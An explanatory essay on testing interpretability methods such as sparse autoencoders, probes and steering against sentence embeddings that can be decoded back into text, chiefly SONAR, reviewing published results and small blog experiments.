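# Text-Decodable Latent Spaces as Ground Truth for Testing Interpretability Methods

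## What it takes to check an interpretability claim

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does between its input and its output. A language model turns text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and puts them through many layers of arithmetic to predict the next piece of text. Training sets the weights used in that arithmetic but doesn't label the vectors in the middle, so researchers have to interpret them afterwards. They may report that one direction in a model's internal space represents French, or that a vector contains the answer to a sum before the model prints it.

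Interpretability claims are hard to check because there is usually no known correct answer to compare them with. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the descriptions are right. A text-decodable latent space can help with the third step. It is a set of internal vectors for which some procedure recovers the corresponding text. If an interpretability method labels a vector "cat" and the vector decodes to a sentence about a dog, either the label or the decoder is wrong.

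### The vectors and the tools for reading them

A latent is any internal vector of a model. A sentence encoder might turn "The cat slept" into a latent of about a thousand numbers. An activation is a latent that a network computes as it runs, at a given layer and a given point in the text. When a model processes the same sentence, it has one activation for "cat" after layer 12 and a different one after layer 13.

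Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, keep one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. At the last word of "The cat slept on the", the total starts as a vector for "the" and must end as a vector from which the model can predict "sofa".

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a latent vector. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that used tricks to get past a model's refusals. The probes were nearly perfect, even on tricks absent from their training data.

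For a probe, the researcher must choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without that choice. It is a small network that rewrites a latent as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each direction in the dictionary is a feature. (Many papers call these directions "latents", which invites confusion.) The activation for "cat" might come out as three parts "animal", two parts "household" and one part "subject of the sentence". Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the encoder and the decoder as

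$$z = f(W^{enc}x + b^{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{dec}z + b^{dec}$$

where $x$ is the latent, $z$ lists how active each feature is, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right].$$

The first term grows with the reconstruction error and the second with the total activity of the features, so a good solution rebuilds the vector from few features. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. The dictionary is much bigger than the vector. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers. The reason for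 this size is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that each concept has a direction and only a few are present at once. The loss does not measure whether the features are meaningful.

There are too many features (73,728) to name by hand, so researchers have a language model name them. They show it the snippets of text on which a feature is most active and ask for a short description. Snippets about kittens, tabbies and litter trays would yield something like "domestic cats".

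The remaining two tools interfere with the model. Steering means adding a vector to a latent to change what the model produces. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a benchmark for steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a chosen output language. A steering vector computed from the plain activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, and one computed from SAE features scored 42.3, though the two were applied at different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a model may complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If copying in one activation from a run on "The Colosseum is in" makes it answer "Rome" instead, that activation carried something that can change the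 answer.

### High scores from networks that learned nothing

All these tools tend to return a result for any input. An SAE trained on any collection of vectors produces a dictionary, and a language model asked for a label will write one. A list of sensible-looking features is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed how weak this evidence is by training SAEs on transformers with random weights.

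*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* covers the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each size, it compares the trained model with three randomised versions. The first replaces every weight with a random draw from a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix. The second does the same but keeps the trained embeddings (the table that gives each token its starting vector) and the matching table at the output end. The third is Pythia before its first training step. The paper also includes a control on which the method should fail. This control uses the trained model but gives each token a new random vector every time it occurs, so that no token has a stable identity.

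They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In fuzzing, a language model sees a label and text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marking is correct, meaning that the feature was active on those tokens. The score is an AUROC, the probability that a correct marking ranks above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

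Trained and randomised models got similar scores, both well above the control. In the paper's appendix, control features had scores such as 0.53, 0.48 and 0.47. A feature at layer 24 of a fully randomised model, with a label about the word "vegetables", scored 0.960. Measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar, and the pattern held when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size or trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text.

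Some false labels still scored well. One feature in a fully randomised model was active on the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez". The labelling model described it as polite expressions of gratitude, perhaps because of "beaucoup", and that label scored 0.946.

Why should a random network yield sensible features at all? One suggestion from Heap and colleagues is that the text supplies the structure and the network merely passes it on. Suppose that an input vector is a sparse mixture of directions, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ is mostly zeros and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

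$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions are new, but the sparse $z$ is unchanged, so we can use an SAE to look for it just as well. "Vegetables" has its own vector at the input and another at the output, many layers later. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more.

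The trained models did differ from the random ones, but the average scores did not reflect the difference. At every depth, features from random models tended to be active on only one or a few tokens. In trained models, features from later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad features still had labels that scored well. Heap and colleagues therefore do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They argue against inferring from a high average score that an SAE has found interesting learned features, and I see no way to defend that inference given their data.

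## SONAR, a sentence space with a built-in decoder

SONAR encodes a sentence as a vector of 1,024 numbers, and a decoder trained with the encoder turns that vector back into a sentence. An SAE label such as "vegetables" is therefore easier to check on a SONAR vector than on an ordinary activation, which nobody can read directly. *SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) presented the space as a tool for comparing and translating sentences in 200 languages. The space suits interpretability work because anyone can download it and each sentence is a single vector.

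### From a sentence to 1,024 numbers and back

The encoder is a transformer with 24 layers. Its input is a token for the language followed by the tokens of the sentence, and its output is one vector per token. SONAR then averages these vectors, a step known as mean pooling:

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the output for token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. According to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024), the layers work with vectors of 1,024 numbers, so $e$ has 1,024 numbers whether the text is three words or a paragraph. The average can still preserve information about word order, because each $h_i$ depends on the whole sentence and on its token's position.

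The decoder is another 24-layer transformer. It starts from a token for the output language and writes one token at a time, each depending on $e$ and the tokens written so far. Unlike the decoder in an ordinary translation model, which has access to every $h_i$, it has only their average, so anything it gets from the input must pass through those 1,024 numbers.

Duquenne and colleagues started both halves from the weights of NLLB 1B, an earlier translation model, and trained them together to minimise

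$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{MT} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{MSE} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{DAE}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{MT}$ is the translation term. For a French sentence and its English translation, it is the negative log-probability that the decoder gives to the correct English tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{MSE}$ is the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. A network trained on this term alone could bring the distance to zero by giving every sentence the same vector, but then the decoder could not translate, and $\mathcal{L}_{MT}$ would be large. $\mathcal{L}_{DAE}$ is a denoising term, for which the decoder must reconstruct a sentence in the same language from a damaged copy.

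The denoising term has a weight of only 0.01, which is surprising because SONAR is useful here for turning embeddings back into text. Duquenne and colleagues ran experiments with other mixtures of the loss terms that explain the low weight. They measured reconstruction with BLEU, which scores the overlap of short word sequences with the original from 0 to 100. They measured the layout of the space with xsim++, the error rate in picking a sentence's English translation from candidates that include near-misses with a changed name or number. Both scores are averages over 200 languages.

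| Training | Reconstruction (BLEU) | xsim++ error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6 |
| Translation and plain copying | 94.6 | 65.7 |
| Translation and similarity | 27.2 | 14.3 |
| SONAR (all three terms) | 32.4 | 15.2 |
| SONAR with a fine-tuned decoder | 41.7 | 15.2 |

A vector of 1,024 numbers can hold a sentence almost word for word. But the network that did this gave a sentence and its translations quite different vectors, and its translations into English were much worse. Duquenne and colleagues chose the space where translations lie close together, even though it reconstructs sentences less exactly.

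### How much of the text comes back

The last two rows of the table describe the same vectors, because Duquenne and colleagues froze the encoder and kept training only the decoder, using random points between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. Reconstruction rose by 9.3 points. So the vectors probably already contained some of the information that the first decoder got wrong, and a failed decoding is weak evidence that a vector lacks the information.

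English scores are much higher than the 200-language average. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) measured 79.5 on FLORES, a standard translation test set, and 70.5 on books from Project Gutenberg. A new English decoder that they trained on vectors with added noise scored 88.0 and 85.6.

BLEU heavily penalizes paraphrase. In one long test sentence, a professor named Ehud Ur cautioned that some diabetes research was in its early days. The decoder changed "cautioned" to "warned", "early days" to "early stages", and "chair" to "chairman", but it preserved the professor's name, his university, its city and province, and the Canadian Diabetes Association.

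Other errors barely lower the BLEU score but change the meaning. In an informal test, someone encoded a paragraph about SONAR, which mentioned that one can embed in French and decode in English. The output instead described text "decoded into French and encoded into English". This is fluent and shares most of its words with the original, but it reverses the roles of the two languages. Anyone using decoded text as ground truth for claims about who did what to whom should first check that the decoder preserves those relations in ordinary sentences.

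SONAR reconstructs long inputs less accurately. Barrault and colleagues split about 10,000 documents into sentences, encoded and decoded them, and found lower scores when they did not limit sentence length, especially beyond 250 characters. They therefore capped sentences at 200 characters. SONAR accepts longer inputs, but it decodes paragraphs into loose paraphrases.

A successor, *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, June 2026), built its encoder from Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta language model with 16 layers. Instead of averaging, the encoder puts a special token at the front of the sentence and reduces that token's final vector to 1,024 numbers. A contrastive loss replaces the squared distance. It pulls translations together and pushes other sentences away, including decoys such as "It was not carrying a special mission unit" when the original sentence lacks the "not".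 The training data cover 4,200 language varieties, along with code and mathematical expressions. On 201 languages, the xsim++ error fell from 15.3% to 6.1%.

Decoding improved less. The new system scored 55.4 for translation into English, compared with SONAR's 52.9, though on Bible texts in 1,560 languages it scored 41.3 to SONAR's 18.7. These scores measure translation, not how faithfully an English sentence is reproduced after encoding and decoding. Janeiro and colleagues also caution that such scores depend on the decoder's training and size as well as on the vectors. In their examples of code data, the source is a snippet and the target is an English description of it, so decoding a code vector may well produce a description too. The editing and probing experiments below all used the older SONAR, and their results may not hold for the new system, which has a different encoder, pooling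 step and loss.

### Adding and subtracting sentences

Two participants in an AI safety training course edited and probed SONAR vectors for their final project. They had about four days each and wrote up the results as blog posts, one of which includes a warning to treat its conclusions with caution. The experiments are small, but concrete enough to show the kinds of questions a built-in decoder can settle.

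The first one was about language. A language model wrote about 300 English sentences with Spanish translations. Each sentence lay close to its translation, closer than any two random sentences lay to each other. The small gap that remained was nearly the same every time, in direction and in length. Averaging it gives a single vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(e_i^{\text{Spanish}} - e_i^{\text{English}}\right)$$

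Adding $v$ to the vector of an English sentence made it almost identical to the vector of the Spanish one, and the decoded text did not change.

The claim that these vectors record the source language is a content claim, one about what information a latent carries, and it appears to be true here. These tests found no sign that the decoder relies on this record, which would be a use claim, one about what later computation does with the information. Decoded text could never have revealed the record, because the user chooses the output language. A vector can thus contain information that its decoder leaves out of the text. If a probe had found this direction first, anyone who took the decoded sentence as the vector's full content would have thought the probe was mistaken. The evidence is limited because the sentences were short, Spanish was the only other language, and $v$ might represent something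 that merely correlates with Spanish in these translations.

The second experiment tested how the vectors encode position. The input was the word "dog" in a row of filler tokens, and the word moved right one place at a time, through about 20 places. Plotted in two dimensions, the vectors formed an arc, with steps that shrank as the word moved right. The decoder usually put "dog" back in the right place in rows of up to about 30 tokens. Adding the difference between the vectors for "dog" in third place and "dog" in second place to the vector for "cat" in second place moved "cat" to third. But with a different filler token, the arc had a different shape and the old shift vectors no longer worked. A researcher who had tried only one filler might have wrongly concluded that a general "move right" direction exists, which is a claim about format, meaning how information is laid out in the vector.

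Word swaps gave a similar lesson. Take the vector for "cat" in fourth place among fillers and subtract the vector for "dog" in fourth place. Added to "dog a bit dog b", the difference produced "cat a bit cat b", with both dogs replaced. To change only the second dog, the difference had to come from rows that already had a "dog" in first place:

$$e(\text{dog, filler, filler, cat, filler}) - e(\text{dog, filler, filler, dog, filler})$$

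Adding this to "dog is happy dog now" gave "dog is happy cat now". So the first vector was a fairly pure "dog to cat" direction, even though it came from a swap in one position. Decoding the result showed this, which nobody could have told from how the vector was made.

One edit, meant to turn "dog a bit dog b" into "dog a apple dog b" by replacing "bit" with "apple", failed and produced "dog a likes dog b". The write-up attributes this to the decoder's tendency to produce valid English, which would keep it from putting a noun where a verb belongs. That may be right, but the write-up gives this subtraction in the wrong order, as "bit" minus "apple", although it gives the earlier ones correctly. If the code also reversed the order, the edit pushed the vector away from "apple", and the failure is not evidence about how the decoder handles grammar.

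Even with the right sign, we can't tell from the output alone where the edit moved the vector. It would help to re-encode "dog a likes dog b" and compare the result with the edited vector. "Likes" is a fair reading of the edit only if the two vectors are close.

Arithmetic on whole sentences has worked less well. In another informal test, someone took "A king is a male monarch", subtracted the matching sentence about a bachelor and added the one about a bachelorette. The result decoded to "A kingwoman is a male monarch." Of four such calculations, one was fully correct (bachelor minus king plus queen gave a bachelorette), one was correct except for a grammatical error, and two were wrong.

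### Probes for correctness

The companion project asked whether SONAR vectors distinguish correct text from incorrect text. It used logistic regression, a kind of linear probe.

For grammar, the incorrect examples were real sentences with their words scrambled, so both classes had the same vocabulary. The probe was right on 93% of held-out cases, and the direction it learned from English also worked in other languages. For code, the examples were short Python functions that either ran or contained an error such as a division by zero, and accuracy was 96%. For arithmetic, the examples were sentences of the form "The result of X + Y is Z", with the wrong answers drawn at random. Accuracy was 76% for addition and below chance for subtraction and multiplication. For chess, the examples were random games in standard notation, some with illegal moves, and the probe did better when there were more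 illegal moves. Further probes for the state of the board, such as whether White still had a queen, did no better than always giving the most common answer.

The write-up presents this as a ranking of what SONAR "understands", and suggests that valid text is easier to compress. Some of the high scores could have simpler causes. A probe can score highly on code by detecting a division by zero, even if it can't distinguish working programs from broken ones in general. And if the random wrong sums came from a different range than the true ones, a probe could identify some of them from the size of Z alone.

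The low scores also need careful interpretation. If "The result of 7 × 8 is 54" is encoded and then decoded exactly, the vector contains all three numbers, which together determine that the sentence is false. The failed probe shows only that it found no single direction separating true products from false ones, which is a fact about the format of the information rather than its presence. Similarly, a chess game that decodes move for move fixes the position of every piece. The decoder lets anyone check whether the moves are in the vector before concluding from a failed probe that the model does not represent the board. This check only works if the text is reconstructed exactly, and SONAR might make errors on long strings of numbers and chess moves.

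### Vectors that no text produced

Most of the vectors discussed so far came from real sentences, so the decoder could be tested by comparing its output with the input. An edited vector, such as one with an SAE feature added, has no original sentence to compare the output with. The same is true of a vector that another model predicts, or one that a method such as ParaScopes produces by translating a language model's activations into SONAR.

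One reassuring fact is that SONAR tolerates random noise. In informal tests, decoding began to break down when the noise was about half as long as the vector itself, or when the cosine similarity with the original fell below about 0.9. These are the same threshold in two forms. In 1,024 dimensions a random vector is almost at right angles to any given one, so noise of half the length brings the cosine down to

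$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.89.$$

Barrault and colleagues studied this on a much larger scale, with 50 million pieces of text. They rescaled each vector $x$ so that its coordinates were comparable, mixed in Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, undid the rescaling and decoded the result:

$$x_\alpha = \text{denormalise}\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\text{normalise}(x) + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon\right)$$

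They did this at nine noise levels, from $\alpha = 0.1$ to $0.9$. The fragility of a text is minus the average similarity between the original and the decoded versions. They measured similarity with BLEU and with the cosine between vectors from an unrelated encoder, which penalizes paraphrase less than BLEU does.

As noise increased, BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity, so the wording tended to be lost before the meaning. Texts varied widely in how much noise they tolerated. Longer texts were more fragile, and short technical phrases were more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. The most fragile 5% typically consisted of hyperlinks, references, ID codes, numbers and text that switches between languages.

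Fragility also depended on the decoder. Both measures declined much more slowly with the decoder that Barrault and colleagues had trained on noisy vectors. This clearly helps with generating text, but it is a drawback for checking interpretability claims, because a decoder that gives the same sentence for a wide range of vectors hides the differences between them. A method might correctly detect that an edit changed a vector even though the decoded text stayed the same.

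### Why random noise is a gentle test

Errors that come from a model or a method are rarely random. Wang (2026), in *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?*, measured how much this matters in ELF-B, a text autoencoder with a diffusion-style generator that refines noise into a latent. Unlike SONAR, ELF-B has a separate vector of 512 numbers for each of 128 token positions. Its decoder scores every word in the vocabulary at each position and picks the highest-scoring one.

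Wang perturbed the latents with either random noise or the error ELF-B's generator makes when it has to produce a latent in a single step, keeping the two the same size. Random noise raised the decoder's cross-entropy (its average negative log-probability for the correct tokens) by 0.13, while the generator's structured errors raised it by 6.07. The decoder got 3.3% of tokens wrong under random noise, the same as with no noise, and 70.4% wrong under the structured errors.

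The geometry explains the gap. Let $w_y$ be the vector of weights that scores the correct token $y$, and $w_j$ the one for a rival token $j$. The distance from the latent $z$ to the nearest point where a rival wins is

$$\delta = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{(w_y - w_j)^\top z}{\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert}.$$

Only movement along one of the directions $w_y - w_j$ can change the output. The median $\delta$ was 5.6, in units where random noise moves the latent by about 1 in any one direction, so random noise almost never crosses the boundary. The generator's errors, like random noise, lay almost entirely in directions that don't affect the decoder's output, but the 2.49% that lay in directions that do affect it was enough to change the output.

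The noise tests on SONAR used only random noise, so they provide little evidence about steering vectors or predicted vectors. Wang did not test SONAR, whose decoder, unlike ELF-B's, fixes each token before writing the next. Wang found that language models of this type are even more sensitive to small structured changes than ELF-B, yet they write coherent text because they choose each word to fit the words before it. In Dream, a model that fills in masked text, removing the step that fixes tokens raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, from 7.3 to 38.6. If the same holds for SONAR, a structured error in a vector would tend to produce a fluent sentence with the wrong content, which is harder to notice than the garbled text ELF-B produces.

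### Large Concept Models and SONAR-LLM

Models that write by predicting SONAR vectors provide direct evidence of this. A Large Concept Model takes a document as a series of vectors, one per sentence, and predicts the next one. SONAR's decoder then turns the prediction into words. SONAR's encoder and decoder stay fixed while the Large Concept Model is trained.

The simplest version minimises the squared distance to the vector of the true next sentence, and the best possible prediction under that loss is an average, $\hat{x}_n = \mathbb{E}[x_n \mid x_{<n}]$. If a story could continue with "She opened the door" or "She ran away", the best prediction lies between their vectors, where there may be no sentence. Barrault and colleagues compared this version with diffusion models, which can produce one specific continuation instead of an average. On web text, the simple model's predictions were closer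 to the true vector, at an average distance of 0.204 against 0.265 for a diffusion model called Two-Tower. But when they decoded each prediction into a sentence, encoded that sentence again and measured its distance to the true vector, both models scored 0.261. The simple model lost its lead because the decoded sentences did not encode back to the vectors it had predicted.

The simple model's sentences also had little to do with what came before them. Barrault and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-2, to measure how much the preceding ten sentences helped predict the generated one. Two-Tower scored 1.134, while the simple model scored −0.105, which means the context didn't help at all. The simple model did well on distance in the latent space, but its decoded text was close to useless.

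The diffusion version was better at generating text. At 7 billion parameters, it summarised news articles about as well as similar-sized language models by one measure of word overlap, though a classifier rated its sentences as less fluent. The model itself was trained only on English, but it also produced usable summaries in Vietnamese, Burmese, Hausa and Welsh, with SONAR encoding the articles and decoding the summaries. This suggests that SONAR vectors carry meaning in much the same form across languages, and it is better evidence than the 300 sentence pairs because a separate model had to compute with the vectors.

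Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, dropped the distance measure altogether. Their model predicts a vector $\hat{e}_t$ for the next sentence, feeds it to SONAR's frozen decoder and takes as its loss the negative log-probability of the true sentence:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \log p_{\text{dec}}\left(s_{t,i} \mid \hat{e}_t,\, s_{t,<i}\right)$$

Here $s_{t,i}$ is token $i$ of sentence $t$. The decoder's weights stay fixed, but the training signal passes back through them to the model that produced $\hat{e}_t$. When GPT-4o judged coherence on short children's stories, the largest SONAR-LLM scored 6.0, the diffusion model 2.9, the squared-distance model 1.3 and an ordinary language model 8.1.

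This loss only requires the decoder to write the right words from $\hat{e}_t$, which need not be a vector that SONAR's encoder would produce. SONAR-LLM can therefore write good text even if its latents aren't laid out like real sentence vectors, and a probe trained on real sentence vectors might fail on them. At least one of its predictions does land near a real vector, though. Dragunov and colleagues end each story with a fixed closing sentence, and their model stops when its prediction has a cosine similarity above 0.98 with that sentence's encoding.

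They also tried training the decoder along with the rest. This didn't improve summaries, but it raised accuracy from 21.6% to 41% on a task that requires finding an exact number in a long text. The gain fits the fragility results, where numbers were among the first details lost, and it suggests that part of the trouble with numbers lies in decoding the vector into words.

### When the decoder supplies the content

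Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, averaged the SONAR vectors of a mild sentence and a more intense version of it, then decoded the result. The decoded sentences were coherent and their meaning fell between the two originals, which the researchers took as support for interpolating in SONAR. The intermediate meaning does support this, but coherence is much weaker evidence because the decoder is trained to write sentences and will produce one from almost any vector. They also moved vectors step by step in the direction that similar passages in US federal regulations tend to take. The results stayed close to the source text where the corpus had many similar passages and became unstable where it had few.

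Why it does so follows from how it writes. By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability of the next token splits into two factors:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, e) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; p(e \mid y_{\le t})$$

The first factor is how likely the token is in ordinary text, given the words so far. The second is how well the vector fits a sentence that begins this way. If the vector is vague on some point, the second factor is about equal for all the candidate tokens, so the first determines the choice. Once the decoder has written "The capital of France is", it will continue with "Paris" whether or not the vector contains any information about Paris. Duquenne and colleagues warn, about their own scores, that the decoder's language modelling may restore information missing from the vector.

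In the extreme case the vector contains nothing. This is a known problem with variational autoencoders for text, which Dragunov and colleagues count among SONAR's forerunners. Such a system encodes a text $x$ as a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over latents, draws a latent $z$ from it and decodes. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(x \mid z)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\right)\right].$$

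The first term is the reconstruction error. The second measures how far each text's distribution over $z$ is from a fixed distribution, $p(z)$, shared by all texts. Let $I$ be the amount of information that $z$ carries about $x$, and $H$ the entropy of the text, which is the lowest loss a language model can reach without a latent. The first term is at least $H - I$ and the second is at least $I$, so their sum is at least $H$ whatever the value of $I$. A decoder that is a perfect language model reaches $H$ while ignoring $z$, so putting information in $z$ can't lower the sum any further. Real decoders are good but imperfect, and with them the latent still often ends up empty, which is called posterior collapse. The decoder still writes fluent text, so checking only how natural its samples are doesn't reveal the problem.

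SONAR has not collapsed. Its loss has no term that penalizes storing information in the vector, and its decoder recovers details that no language model could guess, such as a professor's name, Ehud Ur, or the position of "dog" as the third word in a row of fillers. The remaining risk is partial collapse, where the vector determines the topic and the decoder fills in the rest. One way to measure this is to compare the probability the decoder assigns to a text given its own vector with the probability it assigns given another sentence's vector. If a token is equally probable in both cases, the text's own vector did not help predict it.

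An outside check is better still where one exists. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* maps the output of a vision model into SONAR's space and uses the new Omnilingual SONAR decoder to caption videos. Those vectors had no source text, but the captions could be compared with descriptions people had written of the videos. On one benchmark they scored 23.9 BLEU, compared with 19.6 for the best earlier systems. A decoder that only wrote plausible captions would not have matched them to the right videos. An edited vector usually has no video to check against, and the strongest evidence is the parts of the decoded text that a language model could not have guessed, such as numbers and ID codes, but SONAR loses those first under noise.

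## Sparse autoencoders tested on decodable sentence embeddings

SONAR's decoder is accurate enough on everyday sentences that researchers can check an SAE's labels against the decoded text. *SONAR SAEs*, by Pochinkov and Darmawan, comes closest to this idea. They trained SAEs on SONAR vectors and submitted a paper about them to EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, whose title describes SONAR as "A Sandbox for Interpreting Neuralese". Neuralese is reasoning that a model carries out in vectors instead of text. Nobody can look up the correct reading of a neuralese vector, but researchers know the text behind SONAR vectors, so they can use them to learn which interpretability tools to trust.

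### The SONAR SAEs and their labels

Pochinkov and Darmawan compared four SAE designs, each with 16,384 features, on about 10 million SONAR vectors. The designs differ in how they decide which features are active. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its activity passes a learned threshold. Gated uses one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to decide how strongly. A Gated SAE can halve every activity and double the length of every direction without changing its reconstruction, which can lower a penalty on activity without making the result sparser. Gated Normed is meant to fix this flaw. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activities across a whole batch of sentences, so a complicated sentence can use more features than a simple one. Pochinkov and Darmawan tuned all four to use a similar number of active features, because an SAE that uses more can usually reconstruct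 its input better.

For labelling, they trained a larger BatchTopK model with 131,072 features, or 128 for each dimension of a SONAR vector. An average of 64 features are active per sentence. Training took about 32 hours on one A100 GPU.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote a short label for each feature based on the 10 sentences with the highest activity. It then received 12 shuffled sentences, 4 with high activity and 8 chosen at random, and judged which ones fitted the label. In Pochinkov and Darmawan's example, the label is "sentences that include a lexical item referring to a cat", and the model sorted all 12 sentences correctly.

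They caution that because the same model writes and grades the labels, a high score shows that the model is consistent with itself, not that the label is right. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* raises the related problem that such scores mix up the quality of the labelling with the interpretability of the feature, so a poor label can make a clear feature look obscure.

The test is also easy. Suppose the cat feature were labelled "animals" and 1% of sentences mentioned an animal. The chance that none of the 8 random sentences mentioned one would be $0.99^8$, or about 92%, so the overly broad label would usually get a perfect score too. All 4 positive examples come from the top of the feature's range, so the test doesn't cover sentences that activate the feature only weakly.

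SONAR vectors can be decoded into text, so features can be tested without a grader. One could remove the cat feature from the vector of a sentence about a cat, decode the result and check whether it still mentions a cat. The labelling protocol doesn't use the decoder.

### Edits judged by search results

Without a decoder, researchers have to judge an edited embedding by its effect on something else, usually a search engine. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on OpenAI embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts from astronomy and computer science. GPT-4o labelled the features, and GPT-4o-mini used the labels to predict whether a feature would be active on other abstracts. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science.

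They then took search queries, set one feature to zero, increased another and ran the search again. A language model compared the old and new results and chose the changed features from five options. At a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original query, its choices were about 20% more accurate for SAE edits than for edits where a language model rewrote the query text. This is good evidence that the features control what the search finds, but the results show only roughly what else the edit changed.

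In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) used E5, an embedding model for search, to embed a query about updated safety guidelines for heavy machinery operators. When they set a feature labelled "Industrial Safety" to zero, the top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about rest breaks for drivers and permits for film crews moved up. They write that setting a feature to zero removes its concept without affecting the others. But the original top result was about people who maintain or repair equipment, and the sentences they cite as moving up don't mention equipment. The edit may have removed machinery as well as safety, or the Wikipedia sentences they searched may not have included a better match. Decoding the edited query would show whether it still mentioned machinery.

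Their search also used the SAE's reconstruction of the query rather than subtracting one feature from the original vector. The reconstruction misses about 7% of the variance, so some of the change in the results may be unrelated to safety.

One of Shin and Kim's features was active on sentences about Ajax the football club, a ship called Ajax and the hero of the Trojan War. They call it polysemantic, meaning that it represents several unrelated things, but it may represent only the word "Ajax". With a decoder, one could add the feature to the embedding of a neutral sentence and see whether the decoded text contains only the name or also mentions football.

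### Features that rewrite a passage

In a project from early 2024, a researcher at the software company Notion did have a decoder, because he trained SAEs on the embeddings of Contra, a text autoencoder. He used about 31 million English sentences, and one of the SAEs found around 8,000 features in a space of 1,024 dimensions. GPT-4 labeled each feature based on up to 50 sentences that strongly activated it. It then estimated the share of activating sentences that fit the label and the share of non-activating sentences that did. The label's score was the difference between the two shares. A label such as "Coherent, factual English sentences" fits nearly everything, so it scores close to zero.

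He then edited a short passage about knowledge representation and software interfaces. When he turned up the feature "Sweet Treats and Baking", the decoded text was about "the creativity of ice cream and sweets". Turning up a feature for French changed the passage into broken French, even though the training text was mostly English. SONAR's Spanish shift did not change the output language, because the user sets it.

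These edits are better evidence for the labels than a sorting test, because the decoder never saw the labels. GPT-4 wrote the label "Sweet Treats and Baking" after reading sentences, while Contra produced text about ice cream from a vector. However, the examples are hand-picked, and the write-up does not systematically measure how often an edit works. Labels based only on the most active sentences can also miss a feature's other meanings, according to the write-up.

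The project compared three ways of making an edit. Addition pushes the embedding $x$ along the feature's direction $d_i$. "SAE intervention" encodes $x$, changes the feature's activity from $z_i$ to a chosen value $t$, decodes, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The write-up expects cleaner edits from SAE intervention because the SAE has learned to undo some of the interference between features. But the SAE's decoder is linear, so the edited vector is

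$$x' = (Wz' + b) + (x - Wz - b) = x + (t - z_i)\,d_i.$$

This is equivalent to addition with a different step size, as O'Neill and colleagues point out for their own edits. If SAE intervention preserved more of the original wording, that is most likely because it moved the embedding a shorter distance.

The third method, feature gradients, starts with addition, then adjusts the embedding by gradient descent until its feature activities match the desired ones. For a nautical edit, this kept more of the original sentence structure and ended with "She trains her crew to become better thinkers and more prolific swimmers." In the published code, however, the target appears to be the feature activities of the unedited text. If the project ran this code, gradient descent was pulling the embedding back toward the original embedding, and some of the method's precision may come from partly undoing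 the edit.

The nautical sentence also uses "she", although the original passage was in the first person and the nautical theme doesn't explain the change. An edit that turned up randomness also introduced a "she", so the word may come from Contra rather than from either feature. Decoding the unedited passage would show whether it does, but the write-up doesn't include that baseline.

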